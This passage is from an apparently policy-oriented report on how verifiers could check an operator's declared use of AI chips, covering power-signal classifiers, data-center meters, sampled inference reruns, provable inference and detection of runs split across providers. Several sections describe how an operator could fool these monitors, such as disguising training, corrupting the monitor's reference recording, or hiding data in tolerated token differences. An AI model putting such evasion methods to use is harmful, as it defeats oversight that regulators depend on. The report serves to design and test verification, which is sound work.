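| Timed memory test | Its own timing assumptions | About 1 per minute | 1 chip |

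### Classifiers that learn from examples of training

Researchers usually build a classifier by recording workloads of known kinds and letting a program find the patterns that separate them. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200 data center chip. They read nine counters once a second. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other things, such as physics simulation, video rendering and idling. Their classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings.

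The classifier used 30 seconds of readings to determine whether a chip was training, and it was correct 98.2% of the time. Its accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99% when the researchers tested it on a model of chip that they had left out of the examples it learned from.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings a second, while the chip ran one of 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters or one of 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

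The test was simpler than real monitoring in some ways. Every recording of training included at least one complete optimizer update, the easiest part to recognize. All the inference was prefill, the phase most like training but only part of what a chatbot does.

A probe this fast could also reveal more than the operator agreed to. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and even the parameters of AI models, which an operator would not want a rival state to have. But most of the speed seems unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95% with 256 times fewer readings. A verifier could perhaps offer a slower probe, though the study did not test whether this would protect the operator's secrets.

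Both pairs of researchers also tried disguising training as something else, which lowered detection. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did worst against an evader who had studied an earlier version of it, catching only 43% of a kind of disguise it had not seen before. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every instance. It also caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips together, which is more relevant to large runs.

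A disguise similar to the hardest one lowered the detection rate of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to 48–88%, depending on the language model. When they added a rule that checks for the dip during the optimizer update, the rate rose to at least 98%, with some extra false alarms on new recordings.

The four kinds of disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. Without disguise, the invented operator would need another 55.5 million chip-hours to take its declared model past the threshold. With a 28% slowdown it would need 77 million, and with a 69% slowdown about 180 million, nearly twice the 94.1 million it has to explain. The slowdown could be quite different on a large cluster, but a verifier should account for it when estimating how much an operator could hide.

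### Comparing chips with their declared work

A classifier can misidentify work that was missing from its training examples. Scher and Thiergart suggested starting from the declaration instead. An operator would show that its chips' activity matched an approved signature, such as that of a particular language model doing inference on 128 chips. If nothing matched, inspectors would review the code. Hidden training would then have to closely resemble the declared work, which is harder than looking unlike training.

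In November, Kimpson tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), using 23.4 hours of recordings from a probe on one H200. The monitoring model learned only from declared work (prefill, decode and idling), but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

Kimpson then ran the monitor continuously, with an alarm whenever three of five successive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the result is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur on a busy chip. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 5,700 an hour across the hypothetical cluster.

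The weak point of this approach is the reference, the recording of declared work that defines what is normal. Inspectors have to make it on the operator's chips, while the operator controls what runs on them. Kimpson found that a bad reference could fail in two ways:

- A loud failure produces alarms during declared work. When the reference left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. This makes the monitor useless, but at least the verifier can see that something is wrong.
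- A silent failure misses hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. This can happen if the operator trains a model while inspectors make the reference, because the monitor then treats training as normal.

Training that made up just 5% or so of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold corrupted the reference enough for the monitor to miss one disguised run completely. An honest mistake could have a similar effect. In one test, the recordings used to set the threshold included idling but the recordings the monitor learned from did not, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

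A verifier can test whether a monitor that has flagged nothing is working by running some known training. The monitor that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, whereas a working one flagged all of it. But the corrupted monitor would have passed this test, because it still flagged over 99% of ordinary training. Kimpson therefore recommends test runs that resemble the hidden work as closely as possible. Inspectors should also witness the recording of the monitor's reference and spread it over several sessions. A monitor whose reference came from four minutes of one run wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

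An alarm from this monitor means the chips are running undeclared work, which may not be training. Undeclared non-AI work set it off almost constantly. The hypothetical operator would have to let inspectors record its scientific computing and every model it serves, and Kimpson did not test how much work that would be for an operator with many models.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* built a detector from the power patterns of training alone, using the Llama family of language models. It recognized the training of Qwen, another family, but placed both inference and the training of an image-recognition model further from the Llama training patterns. A detector like this could therefore miss unfamiliar kinds of training.

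### One meter for a whole data center

Putting a probe on each of 50,000 chips would be a lot of work, but a meter on the site's incoming power cable would cover them all. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested that idea in October, using simulated data because they had no measurements from a real facility. In their simulation, one workload, either training or inference, took 90% of the power, and several smaller training jobs ran alongside it.

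Kimpson and colleagues look for the frequency at which training steps repeat. This is difficult because each step has to wait for the slowest chip, so the frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested. Their method, borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research, divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in every frame, and searches for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one frame to the next.

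When the threshold was set to give false alarms in 1% of windows without a large training run, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training. The detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33%, so monthly electricity bills cannot be used for this method.

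Most disguises had little effect on detection over a full day. The most effective one that Kimpson and colleagues found avoided detection in 13% of simulated runs. In small experiments, a model trained with this disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality, but the increase might be different for a large model.

Things other than training can also produce a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with a similar rhythm, including a chip's own power controller and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Their classifiers used more information than the rhythm alone but still labeled each load as training in at least 97% of recordings. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. An operator who knew the list might be able to exploit it.

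### Why most alarms can be false

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.9% of training and 3.06% of other work. In their tests about 97% of alarms were correct, but more than half of the runs were training. A verifier who looks for a small amount of training among a lot of inference would have much worse results. Suppose that 1% of windows contain training:

share of alarms that are correct = (0.01 × 0.989) / (0.01 × 0.989 + 0.99 × 0.0306) ≈ 0.25

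In 10,000 windows there would be about 99 correct alarms and 303 false ones. An inspector who treated every alarm as proof would wrongly accuse the operator about three times out of four. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the classifier would also miss more training.

Repeated measurements can solve much of this problem. An alarm is about 32 times as likely during training as during other work (0.989 / 0.0306 ≈ 32). If the errors in different windows are independent, each alarm from the same job multiplies the odds that the job is training by about 32. The probability of training would be 91% after two alarms in a row and 99.7% after three.

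Kimpson and colleagues use a more careful version of this for their meter. They compare each window with 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run, and use the result to update a running product. A score in the top 1% multiplies the product by at least five, while an unremarkable score reduces it. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the alarm sounded only three times.

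The verifier can also use the overall share of windows that are flagged. If the invented operator had taken its declared model past the threshold at 40% utilization, at least 11.4 million of the 50 million chip-hours declared as inference would have been training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would then flag about 25% of the inference windows, compared with 3% if the operator was telling the truth. The verifier could see a difference that large without knowing which individual alarms were correct.

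All this assumes that errors are independent, and often they aren't. A classifier that mistakes one prefill window for training will probably make the same mistake about the next one. When Kimpson refitted the version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier prepared for disguises, it flagged 100% of declared prefill as training. Suppose that the invented operator honestly used 23% of its inference chip-hours for prefill on separate chips. A classifier that flagged all of those hours, plus 3% of the rest, would also flag about 25% of the inference windows. The honest operator would look the same as the one that broke the rule, and observing for longer wouldn't help.

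Misses can be correlated as well. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs of the best disguise, evidence did not build up over time, so the test would not have caught them however long it continued. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that false alarms at a real site could share a cause that lasts for weeks. A verifier that gets the same alarm many times therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as readings from a second type of sensor or the code of a flagged job.

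### The kind of computation and its purpose

Even a perfect classifier would show only what kind of computation the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart expect a model answering questions about sports to look much the same as one answering questions about cybersecurity. Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning can also resemble serving customers. For job 884213, sensors might confirm that the chips were generating text, but not who it was for.

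Detecting training doesn't establish a violation either. The invented operator's account includes a declared training run and a failed one, and many of its experiments probably involved training. Kimpson and colleagues note that their meter would also pick up permitted training, and that determining a run's size takes other measurements. A companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), examines how far power draw can limit hidden computation.

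None of these studies measured a real cluster with thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one server, and Kimpson's language model had 168 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size assumed for the invented operator's model. Large runs may be easier to detect because their chips have to work in step and exchange a lot of data, but large sites run many jobs at once, which could make detection harder. The studies of real hardware covered only Nvidia chips.

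A verifier may not need a probe on every chip. The extra 55.5 million chip-hours would occupy about 25,700 of the 50,000 chips for the whole 90 days, so a random sample of ten chips would have a better than 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the operator cannot keep the hidden run away from the sampled chips, and a probe clamped to a cable is easy to see. Inspectors would have to move the probes without warning, or fit identical housings to every server and put probes in only some of the housings.

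## The claim that it was inference

The operator attributes 50 million chip-hours to inference, more than to its four other explanations combined. Kimpson could tell inference from training on a single chip, and a verifier might one day do the same across a cluster. But knowing that the computation was inference doesn't establish who wanted the output, and there are at least four possibilities.

| Kind of inference | Who receives the output | Evidence outside the company | Signs inside the data center |
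|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | People or companies outside | Customers' invoices and payments | Demand that follows the working day |
| Internal use | Staff and their AI agents | Almost none | Requests from staff accounts |
| Generating data for later training | A storage system | Almost none | Large output files |
| Rollouts in reinforcement learning | A training job | Almost none | New parameters arriving often |

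Ord's main distinction in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* is between inference for outside users and inference inside a training program. He argues that the effect of growing inference on AI governance depends heavily on which of the two grows. The distinction is not always clear in practice, because an operator can answer a customer's question and later train on the conversation. Dean and Larsen therefore treat customer inference that feeds into training as a separate category. They classify rollouts, evaluations and coding agents as internal inference.

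A verifier outside the company can confirm only the inference that customers paid for. With access to the site, it could probably recognize rollouts too. The model's parameters change with every training update, so the training chips have to keep sending new ones to the chips that generate the rollouts. For a model with 200 billion parameters, this is 400 gigabytes each time, unless the operator compresses the changes. By contrast, a chatbot can serve customers for weeks with the same parameters.

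Internal use and data generation are hard to tell apart, even from inside the company. An agent that fixes the company's software and a program that writes practice problems both produce text that stays internal, and the operator may later train on the text from either.

### How companies divide their compute

A verifier could at least notice an unusual claim if it knew how much compute comparable companies use for inference. Leading AI companies don't regularly disclose this, so the verifier has to rely on estimates. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which roughly $2 billion, or 29%, went to inference for its products. The rest went to research and training, presumably including the compute used for rollouts and generating data.

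The invented operator declared 46% of its chip-hours as inference. If 35 million of those inference hours produced training data, customers received only 14% of all chip-hours. OpenAI's inference share in 2024 lies between the two figures and supports neither. It is also an old figure from a single company, and it measures money instead of chip-hours.

Dean and Larsen's percentages are invented examples, so they can't serve as a benchmark. In their example, a slowdown raises the share of compute for customers from 19% to 51% and cuts the share for making models more capable from 66% to 20%. How an operator divides its compute would therefore depend on the rules it faces as well as on its business.

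### Checking the claim against the number of tokens

Inference produces something countable. At 40% utilization, 50 million chip-hours amount to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose that the operator's models have 100 billion active parameters, the ones that a model uses for any given token. At two FLOP per token for each:

7.2 × 10^25 / (2 × 10^11) = 3.6 × 10^14 tokens

This is 360 trillion tokens, or 4 trillion a day. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers' models, processes roughly 25 trillion a day, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was processing 6 billion tokens a minute for outside developers, or 8.6 trillion a day. The invented operator's claim would be believable from a well-known company but very odd from an unknown one.

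However, published volumes are only a rough guide to computation. They usually include the prompts as well as the answers, and a provider can save the results for a prompt that many requests share, so repeats take very little computation.

The answer also changes a lot with the assumptions. This table gives the number of tokens a day, in trillions, for the same 50 million chip-hours:

| Active parameters | 40% utilization | 20% utilization | 10% utilization |
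|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 billion | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 500 billion | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The highest figure is 100 times the lowest. A verifier can find out the size of the models, but utilization is harder to determine, and 40% is probably too high for inference. Scher and Thiergart give a speed of 5,000 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100s, which works out to about 26% of the chips' 16-bit peak. That speed is for reading prompts, which uses chips more efficiently than writing answers.

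Suppose customers really received only 15 million chip-hours of service at 40% utilization. Their bills would total 108 trillion tokens, or 1.2 trillion a day, and the verifier would ask about the missing 2.8 trillion a day. The operator could reply that all 50 million hours went to customers and that its chips ran at 12% utilization, which would be consistent with the bills.

To test the reply, the verifier should measure how fast the operator's servers run the declared models. Each chip processes 2,000 tokens a second at 40% utilization, but only 600 at 12%. If typical servers process 2,000 tokens per chip per second under ordinary demand, 108 trillion tokens account for only 15 million chip-hours. Inspectors would have to choose which servers to test and when, since an operator hiding other work would benefit from a slow result.

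Revenue is a useful cross-check because customers pay by the token. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 50 million hours would bring in $100 million, or about 28 cents per million tokens. An operator whose published prices averaged $1 per million would have earned that much from only 100 trillion tokens. Discounts and free users complicate the comparison, but the operator should be able to document both.

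It is harder to estimate inference volume from customer numbers now that software agents make so many of the requests. A volume of 4 trillion tokens a day could serve 400 million chatbot users if each needs 10,000, or 400,000 coding agents if each needs 10 million.

Internet traffic is even weaker evidence of inference. At 17 bits per token, 4 trillion tokens a day come to 0.8 gigabits a second, which a fast home connection could carry. An operator could easily send that much encrypted junk data to an address it controls.

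Reliable bills for 15 million chip-hours would not be enough, because the verifier must confirm 24.7 million to rule out even a separate undeclared model.

### Rerunning a random sample

The verifier could confirm many more hours by repeating some of the inference and comparing the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes this its tentative plan A. In outline, sampled recomputation works like this:

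1. Network taps copy the data that enters and leaves the operator's servers. A tap can use an optical splitter, which diverts some of the light in a fiber-optic cable.
2. The taps compute fingerprints of the data and send them to the verifier. The operator keeps the data.
3. The verifier picks records at random. It does this only after it has the fingerprints, so the operator can't tidy up the records it picks.
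4. The operator loads the chosen prompts and answers into a closed computer with no outside connection, along with the model and its software. The computer checks the records against the fingerprints.
5. The computer runs the model on the prompts, compares the new answers with the recorded ones, and reports whether they match.

The verifier has to trust this computer to report accurately, and the operator has to trust it not to leak the model or customers' conversations. The taps matter because an operator that supplied its own records could leave some out.

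Sampling makes the scheme cheap. At 1,000 tokens per request, the invented operator would handle 4 billion requests a day. Suppose the verifier reruns 10,000 of them, and one record in 10,000 is false. The chance of drawing at least one false record on the first day is:

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

After a week it is 99.9%. The reruns would take less than one chip's worth of computation, even if each took ten times as much as the original.

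*Fides*, an open-source test program, simulates a similar protocol. A simulated device hides one training step among its inference and declares all of it as inference. Each check has about a 46% chance of catching the training step, and the chance of catching it at least once in ten checks is above 99.7%. The simulation tests the protocol's logic, but it uses synthetic activity records and no real chips or taps.

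A matching record shows that the operator did that piece of inference, but not how many chip-hours it took. If the operator served 1.2 trillion tokens a day on 15 million chip-hours and trained a model on the other 35 million, every customer record would match, so the verifier would still need the speed test.

The taps can also expose the training itself if it runs across many servers, because exchanging gradients takes far more data than serving text. Almost any random sample of the traffic would contain gradients, and no permitted inference would reproduce them. An operator could avoid this by training within a single group of servers, but a group of 128 chips would need decades to reach 10^26 FLOP.

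Nobody has built such a system for a large data center. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open engineering questions, including whether the light needs amplifying after the split and whether manufacturers could make enough taps in time, and suggests starting with a demonstration limited to inference. Amodo Design, a hardware company prototyping this approach, divided the remaining work into 17 tasks. According to *Fides*, the company rated only four as active and had not started on software for reproducible inference.

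### Why an honest rerun may not match

Inference is hard to reproduce because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Part of this variation is deliberate, since models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones. The operator therefore has to record the random numbers it used.

The rest comes from rounding. Chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling. A tiny difference can change which token the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

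The operator could use software that always adds numbers in the same order, though it would run more slowly. Or the verifier could tolerate small differences. Token-DiFR, a method that *Fides* reimplements, uses the same random numbers in the rerun and checks which token the rerun would have chosen at each step. If the operator's record is honest, nearly all the tokens should match.

Any tolerance for differing tokens lets a cheating operator hide some data in them. If 1% of the invented operator's 4 trillion daily tokens could differ without raising an alarm, it could hide up to 85 gigabytes of other data a day. One full set of gradients for a model with 200 billion parameters takes 400 gigabytes, so ordinary training could not use this channel, though training methods that compress gradients heavily might.

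### Proof without a trusted computer

A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's parameters. The verifier could check the proof on its own computer, so neither side would need to trust an intermediary machine. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still called such proofs infeasible for large models.

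In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic says one possible use is checking compliance with AI pacing requirements, which limit how fast companies may develop AI.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference across the test runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a single processor thread can check it in about 21 seconds.

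These figures also suggest that ordinary inference runs at about 8,000 tokens per second per chip (72 times 110), or roughly 14% of an H100's 8-bit peak. The invented operator's excuse of 12% utilization would therefore not be absurd.

Proving all the operator's inference, at 72 times the compute of running it, would take 3.6 billion chip-hours, 33 times as many as the cluster has. But the verifier can sample here too. Proving one request in 100,000 would take 36,000 chip-hours, or about 17 chips for 90 days, if the overhead is the same for a larger model. The verifier would receive 40,000 proofs a day and could check them with about ten processor threads. So FlashProve looks practical for verification, even though its overhead makes it impractical for everyday use.

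Rounding may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The proof has to cover the answer that the operator's ordinary servers gave, so those servers would probably need to do their arithmetic, including rounding, exactly as the prover does.

The system itself may also contain mistakes. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and wrote one of the two verifiers in it. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree.

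A proof identifies the model, which helps distinguish rollouts from ordinary inference. Each new set of parameters needs a new commitment, and preparing one took about 39 minutes for Maverick. If sampled answers from all 90 days trace back to the same commitment, the operator was not generating them with a model that changed every few minutes. The operator could still have been generating data for later training, because a fixed model can do that.

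### Whether to verify inference first

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a plan for an international deal to delay AI much smarter than humans until 2040. According to Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, the plan proposes verifying inference first and training later. Under inference-only verification, the verifier would establish that the monitored chips run only inference from permitted models, which could support a global pause on training.

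Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into this approach, though she does not call it useless or argue for a rush into training verification. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, she writes, but it would allow some training to continue.

There are strong technical reasons to start with inference. A verifier can rerun an answer from a small input, since even a million tokens take up only about two megabytes. Rerunning one training step requires the model's full training state, which for 200 billion parameters is a few terabytes, about a million times as much. A list of permitted models is also easier to enforce than a list of permitted experiments.

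A system that can approve only inference does not suit the many rules that allow training. The invented operator attributes 37.9 million chip-hours to its declared run, its experiments and its failed run, all of which are legal under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. An operator would be unlikely to accept such a system unless it had already agreed to stop training.

Inference-only verification could still be useful on part of a cluster. If the operator set aside 23,000 chips for verified inference, those chips would account for the full 50 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, the remaining 58 million chip-hours could provide 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so no model whose training started in this period could pass the threshold on the other chips. At 50% utilization, they could provide 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, just enough for a model to pass it. Building the inference tools first therefore seems sensible, but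 a treaty that permits training would need more than those tools.

None of this is available yet, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts the monitoring technology one to two years away. David (in Somerville) writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that verification tools would let them turn back on. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, although 15 already have some basis in commercial products.

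AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that there is no need to wait. It proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, where they could read internal messages, work logs, code and measurements from the chips. The inspectors could learn why someone ran a job, which rerunning it cannot establish. But each country would have to show its rival a great deal of secret research, and it may be hard to find governments willing to do that.

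### What happened to the output

Even if work is proven to be inference, the operator may still train on its output. Suppose a rerun confirms that job 884213, the 14-day batch job labeled "customer-serving", was inference. At 40% utilization, the job produced about 29 trillion tokens, more than the 17 trillion in the declared model's training data. The rerun would match whether a customer ordered the text or the operator trained on it, because the training would happen later and on other chips.

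It is difficult to track where the text goes. All 29 trillion tokens would take up about 62 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. The operator could deliver the text to a real customer and keep a copy, and the operator could never prove that no copy exists.

Starting from the training runs is more practical. The operator could commit to its training data in small pieces, as it does with its inference records. The verifier would then draw random pieces and ask where each came from, or have a closed computer search for text that appears in both the training data and the inference records. A simple search would miss text that another model had reworded. Dean and Larsen count reworded output as feeding into training, so an auditor would need the code that prepared the data as well as the data. The search would also miss a training run at a site that the verifier doesn't monitor.

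Encryption may offer a way around the problem when the inference is for customers. Miller describes private inference, in which a customer sends an encrypted prompt to a protected machine and only the code on that machine can read it. The hardware signs a certificate that identifies the code. If that code encrypts the answer for the customer and keeps no copy, the operator has nothing to train on unless the customer sends the text back. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

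This depends on security features from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which a rival state may not trust. It also works only when the customer is independent. For the 35 million chip-hours without an outside customer, the operator would hold the key itself, and the verifier would have to go back to the training records.

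## The claim that it was research or scientific computing

The hypothetical operator attributes 14 million chip-hours to research experiments and 5 million to scientific computing. Sensors can't do much to test the claim about experiments, because most AI experiments are themselves training runs. The verifier has to find out whether the runs were separate or were pieces of one large run. The label "scientific computing" can cover both weather simulations, which involve no training, and AI models that scientists train.

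### How much compute goes into experiments

A final training run produces the version of a model that a company releases. Epoch AI distinguishes it from the experimental or "derisking" runs that prepare for it. Researchers run an experiment to learn something, such as whether a new design works better than the old one, and usually throw away the model they trained.

Researchers often still need a lot of compute to test whether an algorithm works at larger scale. They typically train the same design at several sizes and extrapolate from the results. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to work out how best to divide compute between a model's size and its training data.

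Final runs take up a small part of what companies spend on compute for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The last two are Chinese companies that disclosed their total research spending when they went public in January 2026. The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of most final runs. MiniMax's share, for example, falls to about 12% without its video models.

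By this standard, the invented operator claims too little research. If its declared run of 13.9 million chip-hours made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of its research and development, the total would be 62 to 145 million chip-hours. The operator reports only 37.9 million for the declared run, the experiments and the failed run. Adding the 35 million chip-hours of inference that may have produced training data gives 72.9 million, within that range. The comparison therefore gives more reason to doubt the inference entry than the experiments.

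It can't show that the operator is telling the truth, though, because Denain and Wu's figure for everything except final runs includes models that companies trained and never released, and a secret model would be counted there too. Three companies are also a small sample, and OpenAI's figure is getting old. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with about $7 billion in 2024.

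Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because researchers wait between runs, debug code and restart failed jobs. If the operator's experiments ran at 20% utilization instead of 40%, they would total only about 10^25 FLOP.

### When small runs belong together

Suppose the scheduler log shows 1,000 experiments of 14,000 chip-hours each. Each experiment would occupy about 580 chips for a day and use 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the declared run. Now suppose the log shows seven runs of 2 million chip-hours, each starting from the checkpoint that the previous one saved. The total compute is the same, but it all went into one model. That model would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and count as posing systemic risk, although each of the seven runs used less than 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

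The fine-tuning loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos describe works the same way. Closing it requires looking at what passed from one run to another.

| What passed between the runs | Should the verifier add them together? |
|---|---|
| Parameters, through a checkpoint or a merger | Yes, up to the point where the later model took them |
| Text or other data that one model generated for another | Add the computation that generated the data, if the rule counts it |
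| The same collected data, such as web pages | No |
| Only what the researchers learned | No |

Several experiments can also contribute to one successor model without contributing to each other. The verifier should then trace the successor's parameters and training data backward and add the compute of each run it finds. The European Commission's guidelines take broadly this approach, exempting experiments if only their lessons are carried forward. Under this definition, an experiment can later become part of a final model, so an operator may have to correct a declaration that was honest when made.

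Saved models are the best evidence of a link between jobs. Two models that start from different random parameters usually end up with dissimilar parameters, while successive checkpoints of one run resemble each other. A closed computer could compare the checkpoints without showing their parameters to the verifier. If the operator has deleted the checkpoints, the launch scripts should still show whether each job started from random parameters or loaded an existing model.

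The verifier could also rerun part of an experiment. The training state of a model with a billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, compared with a few terabytes for the declared model, so a small experiment is much easier to repeat than a large run.

Real research usually leaves behind short jobs that crashed, runs that differ in a single setting, and notes comparing the results. Seven long jobs with identical settings, run one after another, don't look like research. But a large company always has plenty of real experiments to show, and could hide a few pieces of a larger run among them. Inspectors should therefore choose experiments at random, with probability proportional to their chip-hours, rather than accept the operator's selection.

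### Detecting a run that is split between providers

A developer may also split a run across cloud providers. Suppose it does 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training at each of five providers, moving the checkpoint from one to the next. Each provider sees a run well below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but the finished model reaches it. Researchers call this compute structuring. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively easy to detect within one provider and much harder across several, because the providers would have to combine commercially sensitive data.

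Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs. They propose that each provider verify its customers' identities and record the chips, hours, network speed and data traffic of every large job. Each provider would share this information with the others or a regulator, using customer codes instead of names.

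The method has two steps:

1. Each provider sorts its jobs. A job that the customer declares as training counts as training. For any other job, the provider checks the total computation, the speed of computation and the bandwidth between servers against set limits. A job that exceeds all of them counts as training, and a job that exceeds at least one counts as "potentially training".
2. The regulator adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged enough data. If the total computation or speed exceeds the limit, it inspects the customer.

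For a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest that providers start paying attention to a job at 10^24 FLOP, so that they also catch the pieces of a split run. They would set the speed limit so that training a frontier model below it takes at least three years, by which time they expect the model to be out of date. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be about 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 1,000 of the invented cluster's chips at peak speed.

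They conclude that the method would catch every kind of splitting they consider, except training in which the pieces hardly communicate. They base this on how the method should work and did not run it on real jobs, so there is no detection rate or false alarm rate.

The false alarm rate would probably be high. The method adds up a customer's consecutive jobs without checking whether any parameters passed between them, so 1,000 unrelated experiments can look the same as one run split into 1,000 pieces. The invented operator's experiments kept an average of about 6,500 chips busy, well over the speed limit. If it had rented those chips, the method would have flagged it, and an inspector would still have had to examine the checkpoints. Even so, the method is useful because the regulator can use it to choose which customers to visit.

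Researchers disagree about how much the method depends on correct classification at each provider. Seferis and Fist argue that rough sorting is enough, because a customer can add fake activity to a training job but can't reduce the computation, speed and bandwidth it needs. Rahman and Tajdari write that the defense fails if customers can disguise training as other work. Both can be right, because rough limits are hard to evade but also flag every large chatbot service. A regulator that wants fewer pointless inspections needs a more precise classifier, which customers may be able to fool. If just one of the five providers in the example misclassified its piece as a weather simulation, the total would fall to 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the model would not be caught.

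Heim and colleagues suggest a threshold so low that a developer would have to split its work among more than ten providers to evade it. This would deter splitting only while there are fewer than ten providers to choose from, an assumption that may also stop being true. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents out part of its data centers to Anthropic and Google, among others.

Training at several sites at once is the harder case. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut communication about 500-fold, but with models of at most a billion parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet at sites that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. To synchronize the invented operator's 200-billion-parameter model that often, each site would have to send about 400 gigabytes each time, or 1.4 petabytes over 90 days, without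 compression. A provider could notice that much traffic, but other customers also move petabytes, and the developer could delay some exchanges to break up the regular pattern.

### Capability research and other research

An operator's reason for doing an experiment makes no difference under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it matters a great deal under rules that limit how much compute a company may use to make AI more capable, such as the 15% cap that Dean and Larsen consider. Under such rules, the operator would want to describe as much of its research as possible as having some other purpose.

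Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their definition covers experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They exclude research only if its effect on capabilities is minimal.

The line is hard to apply, for example, to training a model on human feedback. Developers use this training to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so they can reasonably call it safety work. But it also makes the models more useful. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Pistillo and Villalobos also note that developers use fine-tuning both to align models with human preferences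 and to bring out their capabilities.

Filtering training data is another hard case. Removing texts about dangerous viruses is a safety measure, but the same software can remove badly written texts and so produce a better model. Tests for dangerous abilities can also lead to better models, because testers have to find ways to get the model to perform at its best. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, any of this work is capability research if it improves capabilities at all.

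One objection is that somebody has to judge what helps. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They argue that the exact line isn't very important as long as a company can't use its other internal compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities. This goal is reasonable, but an auditor would still need to predict the effects of research before anyone knows the results.

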